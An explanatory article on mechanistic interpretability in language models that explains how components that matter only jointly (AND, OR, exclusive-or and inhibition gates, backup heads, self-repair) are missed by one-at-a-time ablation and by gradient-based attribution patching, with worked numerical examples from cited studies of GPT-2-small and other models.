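# Detecting Features That Matter Only Jointly in Neural Networks

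## What does it mean for features to matter only jointly?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the work consists of finding which internal parts produce a given behaviour, usually by disturbing one part at a time and watching the output. This works well if each part contributes independently of the others, but it can fail when parts depend on one another. Two parts may do the same job, so that removing either one alone changes nothing but removing both destroys the behaviour. A part may also have an effect only when another part is active. Such parts matter jointly, and scoring them one at a time can make them seem unimportant.

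### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the transformer, the predominant design. Each layer adds to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information through the model. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which consist of neurons, transform the activations at each token separately. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

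Heads and neurons are easy to identify but hard to interpret, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. This works if only a few concepts are active at a time. A direction that researchers take to stand for one concept is called a feature. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this rewriting leaves errors large enough to hurt a model's performance, and that the field still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

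A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron or a feature. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on some other input. Activation patching is the general form of the last option. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it into a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which ones carry the landmark's identity, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark.

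Patching can run in either direction. A removal test (noising) inserts corrupted values into an intact run to find what breaks the answer. A restoration test (denoising) inserts intact values into a corrupted run to find what restores it. Researchers use many such tests to identify a circuit, a set of components and connections said to produce the behaviour. One much-studied circuit in the model GPT-2-small performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as predicting "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to".

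### The interaction of two components

Take two components, A and B, and one number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Each component is either on (left alone) or off (ablated), which makes four possible runs. Write f for the measured output. The interaction of A and B is

f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

Regrouping the terms makes the meaning easier to see:

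[f(both) − f(B only)] − [f(A only) − f(neither)].

This is the effect of switching A on while B is on, minus the effect of switching A on while B is off. If B makes no difference to what A does, the result is zero. Exchanging A and B gives the same number.

Four small cases cover most of what can happen. In each, the output lies between 0 and 1.

| Case | f(neither) | f(A only) | f(B only) | f(both) | Interaction |
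|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

AND, OR and the sum all give 0 when neither component is present and 1 when both are. A researcher who only switches A and B on or off together therefore cannot tell which of the three applies, and needs runs with just one component on to learn how the two combine. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate AND with an invented circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize", in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" only when both words are present. OR describes components that can each produce the full effect alone, including backup heads, which take over when another head fails.

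With exclusive-or, either component alone produces the output, but both together do not. Adding both at once therefore leaves the output unchanged, so a joint test would miss two components that each have a large effect.

Two features are synergistic when their joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects (a positive interaction), and redundant when it is smaller (a negative interaction). *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports both kinds of interaction for a feature of the small model Llama-3.2-1B that responds to words beginning with J. Its synergy score with a later feature for given names is about +0.156, and the model handles names like "Jacob" better with both active than with either alone. Its score with a feature for "Jacob" specifically is about −0.375, probably because the two encode overlapping evidence for the same token. These labels describe how the joint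 effect compares with the sum, and need not describe the mechanism. For example, exclusive-or counts as strongly redundant because its interaction is negative, even though neither component duplicates the other.

The sign of a pair term also depends on whether one adds components or removes them. Suppose we measure how far the output drops from the intact state. In AND, removing A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so the joint loss is 1 less than the sum of the individual losses. In OR, removing either component alone changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1, so the joint loss is 1 more than the sum. Pair terms computed from removals therefore have the opposite sign to those in the table. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses removals, so a reader has to flip the sign of every pair term in it before comparing them with results from adding components.

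Even if ablating features together has less effect than the sum of ablating them separately, a model may still have gates that need several features at once. Removing one input to an AND gate turns it off, so removing the rest adds nothing. The ratio of the joint effect to the summed separate effects is therefore 0.5 for an AND of two features and one third for an AND of three. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biological model, reports average ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. It interprets these ratios as redundancy and infers that the model has no gates that need several features at once, but AND gates would also account for the near-zero extra effect it found for most third features.

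### Groups of three and more

For a larger group the definition alternates signs in the same way, a pattern known as inclusion and exclusion. With three components,

I(ABC) = f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none),

where f(AB) is the output with A and B on and C off. For a set S of any size, I(S) is the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × f(T) over all subsets T of S, where |S| is the number of components in S. That number is the interaction order: two for pairs, three for triples.

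These terms rebuild the output exactly. For any set S,

f(S) = the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty set.

This follows from replacing each I(T) by its definition and counting how often each output f(L) appears. If L lacks m of the members of S, there are "m choose k" sets between L and S with k more members than L, and each contributes f(L) with sign (−1)^k. The total coefficient of f(L) is (1 − 1)^m, which is zero unless m is zero, so only f(S) remains. The argument doesn't depend on what f is, so it holds for any function of n on/off components, however complex the network between them and the output.

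This split is also unique. The output with every component off determines the constant term, the outputs with one component on then determine the single-component terms, and so on for pairs and larger sets. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adopts them for neural networks because no other measure of AND-type interactions can reconstruct the output on every subset.

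If a and b are 1 for on and 0 for off, the cases in the table can be written as the polynomials ab for AND, a + b − ab for OR, a/2 + b/2 for the sum and a + b − 2ab for exclusive-or. The coefficient of ab is the interaction. An OR of three components is a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc. Its triple term is positive even though the three components are perfect substitutes, so the rule that a positive interaction means synergy does not extend beyond pairs.

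Interpretability work mostly relies on two approximations, both of which cut the expansion short. A first-order model keeps the constant and the single terms, and a pairwise model also keeps the pairs. An AND of three components has no single or pair terms, so both truncated sums are 0 for every combination and miss the one case where the output is 1. Truncating is tempting because the full expansion of n components takes 2^n runs. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, study 16 SAE features per prompt, keeping some features' contributions to an activation and subtracting the others. Testing every combination would take 65,536 runs per prompt. They instead sample 256 combinations and use them to fit a first-order model, which has 17 coefficients, and a pairwise model, which has 137.

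An SAE represents an activation as a sum of features, but those features can still interact in the computation that follows. Ma and colleagues prove that the first-order model is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly (up to a constant) over the activations tested. This condition does not hold in general, because attention and neurons are nonlinear.

### Relative to what?

A component matters only jointly if changing it alone does not affect the output, but changing it along with others has an effect that changing the others alone would not. Whether a component meets this definition depends on the starting state. If the output is A AND B and both are off, switching on A alone does nothing, so A matters only jointly. If both are on, switching off A alone turns the output off. The reverse holds for A OR B, where changing A alone affects the output if both start off but not if both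 start on.

With two components, the starting state changes their individual effects but not their interaction. With three, it also changes the interaction between a pair. In an AND of three, the interaction between A and B is 0 when C is off and +1 when C is on. In an OR of three, it is −1 when C is off and 0 when C is on. "The interaction of A and B" is therefore incomplete without the state of the rest of the network. Ma and colleagues average the pair's interaction over many such states, which gives ½ for the AND if C is on half the time. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which is about input words rather than components, uses two expansions, one starting with all inputs absent and the other with all inputs present. The choice of expansion affects how simple a circuit looks. An OR of two inputs takes three terms (+1, +1 and −1) in the first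 expansion, but only one pair term of +1 in the second, using that paper's sign for OR terms.

The measured interaction also depends on which values replace the ablated activations, and no choice is neutral. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, x times y, and on the current prompt x is 2 and y is 3. Under zero ablation the four runs give 6, 0, 0 and 0, so the interaction is 6. If we instead replace each activation with its average, and the averages are 2 for x and 1 for y, ablating x changes nothing and the interaction is 0. For this function, the interaction is always the product of the two activations' differences from their replacement values. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some projects use zeros, some use averages and some use values from other inputs. It cites an argument for using values from other inputs,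 which is that zeros and averages can push a model into states that no real input would produce.

Whether two components appear additive, redundant or synergistic also depends on the output measure and the baseline. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and its only rival. Their effects are additive in logits but not in probabilities. Starting from a logit difference of 0, the probability of the right answer is 0.50 with neither, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is −0.28 and the components appear redundant. Starting from −4, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, so the interaction is +0.28 and they appear synergistic. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for roughly this reason, since components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logit difference follows that sum closely.

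Accuracy is an even coarser measure, because it changes only when the right answer loses its lead. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablating one name-specific SAE feature in GPT-2 lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average on prompts where that name was the answer. Ablating fifteen such features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The paper takes this as a sign of redundant pathways, which may be right. But the right answer's lead could also shrink a lot without changing accuracy. Each feature also had almost no effect on prompts about other names, so most of the fifteen ablations probably had little effect on any one prompt.

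### Leaving interactions out

Most interpretability studies report single effects but not interactions. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* that this omission is itself an assumption: "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!"

Their framework, which they set out formally in *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), drops the on/off switches. Each input or component has an actual value and a reference distribution of values it might have taken instead. The output then splits exactly into an overall average, a term for each input's own value, a term for each pair, and so on upward. If x and y vary independently in the reference distribution, the pair term is

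f(x, y) − (average over y) − (average over x) + (average over both),

the same four-part pattern as before, with averages in place of ablated runs. Exclusive-or is instructive under this definition. If each input is on half the time, the average output is ½, and it remains ½ after one fixes either input alone. Both single terms vanish, and the whole of the output's departure from its average is interaction.

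Because the split into single effects and interactions is exact, an explanation that lists only single effects treats the interactions as zero. It is accurate only to the extent that the omitted terms are small or cancel, which an experiment can test. This does not establish that interactions are large. Someone who expects them to be negligible can accept the argument, but MacLeod and colleagues ask that person to check.

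Measuring every term is impractical for more than a handful of components, so MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that needs fewer runs. They propose ablating a group of components together, ablating each one alone, and comparing the joint change in output with the sum of the single changes. For n components, this takes n + 1 ablated runs and one intact run. If the two differ, some components in the group interact, but the check does not identify which ones. MacLeod and colleagues acknowledge that if the two match, the group either has no interactions or has interactions that cancel.

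Interactions can cancel even in a simple circuit. Suppose the output is (A AND B) + (C OR D), with all four features on. Removing A or B alone lowers the output by 1, and removing C or D alone doesn't change it, so the four individual effects sum to 2. Removing all four together also lowers the output by 2. Comparing these two totals therefore detects no interaction in the group, even though each pair interacts as strongly as an AND or an OR allows.

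The result also depends on which group one tests. Gong and colleagues ran this comparison on the IOI circuit, where the intact logit difference is 2.57. Jointly ablating the three main heads that write the answer reduced the logit difference by 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the sum of their single effects. Jointly ablating eight backup heads reduced it by 0.30, compared with a sum of 0.37. Each set is close to additive when tested separately, but jointly ablating all eleven heads reduced the logit difference by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 sum of their single effects.

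## Why can removing one component at a time miss a cause?

Ablating one component of an intact model shows whether the behaviour persists without it, but not whether the component helps to produce the behaviour. When two components can do the same job, removing either one alone has no measured effect, so a search that removes components one at a time can miss both.

### Removal and restoration tests

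With two components, A and B, the removal effect of A is f(both) − f(B only), the drop in output from switching A off in the intact model. Its restoration effect is f(A only) − f(neither), the rise in output from switching A on, starting with both off. The table gives both effects for the four earlier cases and for inhibition, where the output is 1 only if A is on and B is off. A negative removal effect means that the output rises when the component is removed.

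| Case | Component tested | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Removal minus restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | either | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | either | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | either | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | either | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Inhibition | A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Inhibition | B | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Removing one component at a time misses both causes when either is enough to produce the output (an OR), because the other keeps the output on. Restoring one at a time instead misses both causes when the output needs them together (an AND), since the other is still off.

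The last column is the interaction of A and B, because the regrouped definition is the removal effect minus the restoration effect. So two tests of a single component, from opposite starting points, measure a joint effect that neither test measures alone.

In a larger network, B can stand for everything other than A. The removal effect of A is the sum of all terms I(T) whose set T contains A, and the restoration effect is I(A) alone. Their difference is the total of A's interactions with the rest of the network, and measuring it takes only two runs per component plus two reference runs. But interactions with opposite signs can cancel in this total. Suppose the output is (A AND B) + (A OR C). Removing A lowers the output by 1, because the AND turns off while C keeps the OR on. Restoring A alone raises the output by 1, because it turns on the OR but not the AND. The difference is zero, so A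 appears independent even though it interacts with both B and C.

### Sorting connections into gates

Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that each of the two tests misses causes that the other can find. Chen, Zhu and colleagues built a method on this observation in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). They study the connections, or edges, through which several sender components feed one receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share.

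A simple network can implement all three. Suppose two heads each contribute 1 when active, and let x be their total. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged, so ReLU(x − 1) is an AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR, and ReLU(x) is an ADDER.

Removal tests detect the edges of AND and ADDER gates, and restoration tests detect those of OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore run a circuit-discovery algorithm once in each direction and compare the two circuits. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the removal circuit, OR if it appears only in the restoration circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. This requires at most twice the computation of the original algorithm.

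To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver in GPT-2-small on the IOI task. The table gives their figures for the gate's remaining effect on the output, measured in KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). The last column is calculated from these figures using the interaction formula.

| Label | Both edges kept | First edge only | Second edge only | Neither | Interaction |
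|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.03 |

The close match with the three ideal patterns is partly expected, because the labels already come from removing and restoring individual edges. The check also shows that the patterns hold when only the edges into one receiver change.

### Why a faithful circuit keeps one branch of an OR

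A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Keeping one branch of an OR gate works as well as keeping both, and discovery methods favour small circuits, so they drop the other branch. The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate.

Some methods keep only one branch of an OR, where either branch alone is enough, and which one they keep is arbitrary. ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output, removing edges in turn and making each removal permanent if it barely changes the result. It removes the branch it reaches first, then keeps the other because that branch has become necessary. EdgePruning learns by optimisation which edges to keep, and its starting values determine which branch remains.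 Edge attribution patching (EAP) finds neither branch because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all other edges stay intact.

Chen and colleagues tested this by discovering 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, combining restoration with removal reduced the average disagreement by about 127 edges for ACDC and 510 for EdgePruning, but by only 15 for EAP. We would expect this if much of the disagreement came from arbitrary choices between OR branches, since EAP makes no such choice.

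Completeness is meant to catch the missing branches, but researchers measure it in different ways. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who first described the IOI circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, require the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same components. Chen and colleagues instead ablate the whole circuit and check whether the model fails. After they ablated a 5,000-edge EAP circuit, GPT-2-small still answered 29% of IOI prompts correctly if the circuit came from removal tests, 13% if it came from restoration tests, and 9% if it came from both. With ACDC, the figures were 26%, 22% and 21%. Most of the improvement comes from the restoration tests with both algorithms, but it is larger with EAP.

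A circuit is complete here if removing it makes the model fail. The smallest complete circuit needs every branch of an OR gate but only one branch of an AND gate, because cutting a single input disables an AND. Such a circuit could not produce the behaviour on its own, so it is not faithful. Only a circuit with every edge of all three gate types is both faithful and complete.

### How common are the gates, and how much do they contribute?

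The measured share of each gate type depends heavily on the discovery method. In IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, 57% of the edges EdgePruning found were ADDER edges, whereas ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three types. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to edge selection: EdgePruning scores edges individually, so it undervalues gates whose effect is spread over several edges, while ACDC keeps every edge above a threshold without ranking them.

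The ratio of AND to OR edges is even less informative about the model, because the procedure nearly determines it. AND edges are those found only in the removal circuit, and OR edges are those found only in the restoration circuit. If the two circuits are the same size, they must have equal numbers of these unshared edges, whatever the network computes. Chen and colleagues use circuits of about the same size because a mismatch would mislabel many ADDER edges as AND or OR.

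Replacing a whole ADDER gate changed the output the most on IOI and two other tasks, one about ordering years and one about grammatical agreement. AND and OR gates had smaller effects, about equal to each other. Selection probably explains part of this result, because an edge counts as ADDER only if it has a substantial effect in both tests, whereas AND and OR edges have to pass only one.

AND gates mostly take input from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head, which helps detect that a name has occurred before, needs input from both heads that spot duplicates and heads that carry information forward by one token. OR gates almost always take input from heads with the same role, usually in nearby layers, which fits the idea that these heads are interchangeable.

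*CLUE* (2025) applies the gates to unlearning, which aims to remove some of a model's knowledge and preserve the rest. It treats ADDER gates in the circuit for the unwanted knowledge as OR gates, because destroying a sum completely requires cutting every input, as with an OR. It treats those in the circuit for the rest as AND gates, because preserving a sum requires keeping every input, as with an AND.

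### Are three gates enough?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) state in the preprint of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. They repeat this claim in the introduction of the conference version, but acknowledge in its limitations section that other gates, such as exclusive-or, may exist. They argue that the three labels still cover every edge in the two circuits. This is true by construction, because each edge appears in one circuit, the other or both, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct.

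The first table includes two cases that the method would mislabel. In an exclusive-or, both tests show an effect of size 1 for each component. Because KL divergence does not capture the direction of the change, the method would label both edges ADDER, even though removing both components together changes nothing. In the inhibition case, the removal test detects only B and the restoration test detects only A. The method would therefore label B's edge AND and A's edge OR, although the two edges form a single gate that is neither an AND nor an OR.

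Switching a component on never lowers the output of an AND, OR or ADDER gate, or of any combination of them. These gates therefore can't compute an exclusive-or or an inhibition, where switching a component on can lower the output. Allowing negative weights removes this limit, because the expansion into interaction terms can express any function of on/off components as a weighted sum of ANDs. But the claim would then hold for every such function, so we would learn nothing specific about language models from it.

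Inhibition does occur in language models. Wang and colleagues found two "negative name-mover" heads that reduce the correct name's lead, so disrupting their direct path to the output increases it. They also found S-inhibition heads, which stop later heads from attending to the repeated name (the subject, or S). The gate study places S-inhibition heads among the inputs to an AND gate. The two descriptions are compatible because suppressing the wrong name is one of the conditions for producing the right one. A head that inhibits the wrong answer can therefore look like a necessary input when one measures the right answer.

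Both tests can miss a cause even in a circuit built only from AND and OR gates. If the output is (A OR B) AND C, removing A alone leaves the output on because B is enough, and restoring A alone leaves it off because C is still off. The same holds for B, so both components score zero in both tests, although removing them together turns the output off. In the expansion, A's pair term with C (+1) and its triple term with B and C (−1) cancel. The preprint avoids this problem by assuming each receiver connects directly to the output, and the conference version acknowledges that greedy search can miss OR gates that lie beneath an AND. Testing every combination of components would find them, but is impractical for large circuits.

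The labels also divide a continuum into categories. Suppose either of two components alone produces 0.7 of the output, and both together produce 1. Each has a removal effect of 0.3 and a restoration effect of 0.7. The method would label the pair an OR with a threshold of 0.5 and an ADDER with a threshold of 0.2.

### Self-repair

The components of a language model can affect one another, unlike the inputs to a logic gate. Later components use the outputs of earlier ones, so ablating one component can change what later ones do. When these changes compensate for the loss, the effect is called self-repair.

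McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when converted straight into logits. The total effect is how much that logit drops after ablating the layer and letting all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because ablation also disrupts later layers that rely on the missing output.

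McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and measured how the direct effects of the others changed. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 increased the contribution of those in layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though it is only partial on average. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages backups to develop, does not explain the effect, because this model was trained without it.

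At least three mechanisms can produce self-repair, and they have different implications for the search for causes.

Backup heads take over a job that another head normally does. This case is the closest to an OR gate, and removing one head at a time misses a real second cause.

In erasure, some feed-forward blocks (MLPs) subtract part of what attention layers have written. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts half of that. Ablating the attention layer removes both the 4 and the later subtraction of 2, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 4, even though no other component has taken over the layer's role. McGrath and colleagues observed this pattern in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced it to individual neurons in the small model Pythia-160M.

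They also identified layer normalisation as a source of compensation. A transformer repeatedly rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a large contribution usually shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies what remains. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 8 at right angles to it. The total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, which gives the answer a score of 0.6. Without one head, the length is about 8.5 and the score is 0.35. The score would be 0.30 if the stream were still divided by 10, so the remaining head contributes more even though its output hasn't changed. Compensation can also arise within an attention head's softmax, where it matters mainly for gradient-based estimates.

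### The backup heads of GPT-2-small

The IOI task is the best-documented example of backups. To complete the prompt about Mary and John, the model has to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues trace this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In the last step, three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When researchers ablate these three heads, backup name-movers take over this step.

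Gong and colleagues measured how the work shifts. Removing the three primaries lowers the 2.57-logit margin by only 0.28, but the direct contributions to that margin change far more:

| Heads | Intact model | Primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name-movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The primaries directly contribute 2.52, but their individual removal effects sum to only 0.30, so removing them one at a time understates their direct role about eightfold.

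The table also shows that the backups supply only about half of the compensation. The rest comes from heads outside the documented backup group, whose combined contribution shifts from opposing the right answer to supporting it. One of the two negative name-movers is repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contributions rise most, so part of the compensation probably comes from heads opposing the answer less rather than supplying it.

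Removing all eleven primaries and backups has an effect of 1.30, which is 0.63 more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This excess comes entirely from interactions between the two groups, since neither group shows an excess on its own. Removing the eight backups has an effect of 0.30 when the primaries are present and 1.02 when they are gone. A random set of the same size showed almost no excess.

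This is redundancy, but the backups matter gradually more as the primaries weaken. When Gong and colleagues weakened the primaries in steps of 25%, the average damage from removing one backup rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104. The effect of removing random comparison heads did not grow this way.

Two further experiments help show what causes the repair. In the first, Gong and colleagues removed the primaries but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the repair. In the second, they kept the normalisation factors fixed at their intact values. The backups retained about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of that growth. Both experiments used a list of backups from earlier research. Without such a list, researchers have to search for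 backups, for instance with conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their ablation effects grow once the primaries are removed.

With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still 1.27, about half its original value, so other components also help to favour the right name. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast among the MLPs. The model remained good at the task when they ablated any one MLP after the first, but could not do it when they ablated all of those MLPs together. They did not compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects, so the failure could reflect backups or many small contributions adding up.

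## When does attribution patching give a wrong answer, and do its corrections recover interactions?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which soon becomes impractical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients. The estimate can be wrong about the effect of a single patch, and most corrections fix this error. Adding up the effects of single patches to predict their joint effect introduces a different error, which remains even if each individual effect is exactly right.

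### The estimate and its error

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. One backward pass through the model computes it for every activation. Let a be a component's activation, δ the difference between the replacement value and a, and M the output measure. Attribution patching uses the approximation

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ,

which is the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. Scoring all components takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass.

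Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. If the rate changes, the error is about ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the patch's change to the activation and H (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. Doubling the size of a patch doubles the estimate but quadruples this error, so the method works best for small patches.

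Now suppose we change two components, adding a fraction s of A's difference to A and a fraction t of B's difference to B. Write F(s, t) for the output and subscripts for derivatives at the starting point. To second order, changing both fully moves the output by

F_s + F_t + ½F_ss + ½F_tt + F_st.

The first two terms are the attribution patching estimates. The next two are the curvature along each component's own patch, which causes the errors in the estimated single effects. The last is a cross term, which doesn't affect the result of patching either component alone. If F is smooth, the interaction of A and B is exactly the average of the cross derivative over all s and t between 0 and 1. Correcting for curvature therefore need not help estimate the interaction, and vice versa.

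In the following examples all the gradients are zero at the start, so attribution patching predicts no effect for any patch.

| Output | Change to both inputs | Effect of each single patch | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ab (AND) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a + b − ab (OR) | 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (x + y)² | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The estimate is wrong about each patch for x² + y², even though the inputs don't interact. For AND and OR, it is exactly right about each patch but misses that changing both inputs moves the output by 1. The gradient of AND, ab, is (b, a), which is zero at (0, 0). The gradient of OR, a + b − ab, is (1 − b, 1 − a), which is zero at (1, 1). The second derivatives in a alone and b alone are also zero, so correcting for curvature changes nothing. Only the cross derivative, +1 for AND and −1 for OR, captures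 the joint effect. For the last function, the estimate is wrong about each patch and also misses the interaction.

From the opposite starting points, the gradient of AND or OR with respect to each input has size 1, which again gives the exact effect of patching that input alone. Adding the estimates for the two inputs gives a joint effect of size 2, twice the true one.

### Early tests against true patching

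Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections. They compared its scores with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The fit was weak (R² = 0.27). They inferred from the slope of the best-fit line (0.531) that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

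The two numbers don't support that inference. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 implies that the estimates and the true effects have almost the same spread. Swapping the axes would also give a slope of about one half, and the same reasoning would then suggest that the estimates are too small. Attribution patching did overestimate the effects of some outlying edges. When Syed and colleagues moved one such edge gradually towards its corrupted value, the output rose more and more slowly, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

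EAP nevertheless outperformed ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Poor estimates can still rank components usefully, though the hand-found circuits are an imperfect reference.

Attribution patching can also fail because of the output measure. KL divergence from the intact model has its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every gradient is zero at that point, as with x² + y² at the origin. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference.

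Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Researchers can catch overrated components by checking the highest-scoring ones with real patching, but they will not check components with low scores.

One source of error in attribution patching is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. If one score is far above the rest, its weight stays close to 1 under small changes, so the gradient is near zero even though a full patch may shift the weight a lot. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the new query or key, and use gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys together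 takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause of error is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, ten times too small. The proposed fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. A component whose effects truly cancel can also score highly, so GradDrop partly measures whether a component has influence by any route.

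With both fixes, the method found the most important components using less compute than the alternatives tested on single prompt pairs. But it still estimated only the effect of patching one component alone, so even a perfect estimate would give a backup head a score near zero.

### When softmax hides a joint effect

In the saturation case, the gradient misestimates the effect of a single patch, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the gradient is right and the single effect is itself misleading. An attention head outputs an average of value vectors, one per token, weighted by its attention weights. Suppose the weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the values are [1, 1, 0], so the output is 1. Ablating either of the first two attention scores alone moves its weight to the other token,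 which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both moves all the weight to the third token and the output falls to 0, so the head acts as an OR of the first two tokens.

The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let s_j be the weight on token j, and g_j the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Raising score j slightly increases its own weight at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and reduces each other weight k at the rate s_j s_k. Adding up the consequences gives the gradient for the score:

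s_j × (g_j − the weighted average of all g).

If every token with substantial weight has the same g, the average is almost equal to g_j and the gradient is close to zero. Edin and colleagues prove that if all tokens with weights above a threshold ε have equal g, the gradient for any of their scores is at most ε times s_j times the sum of the differences between g_j and each remaining token's g.

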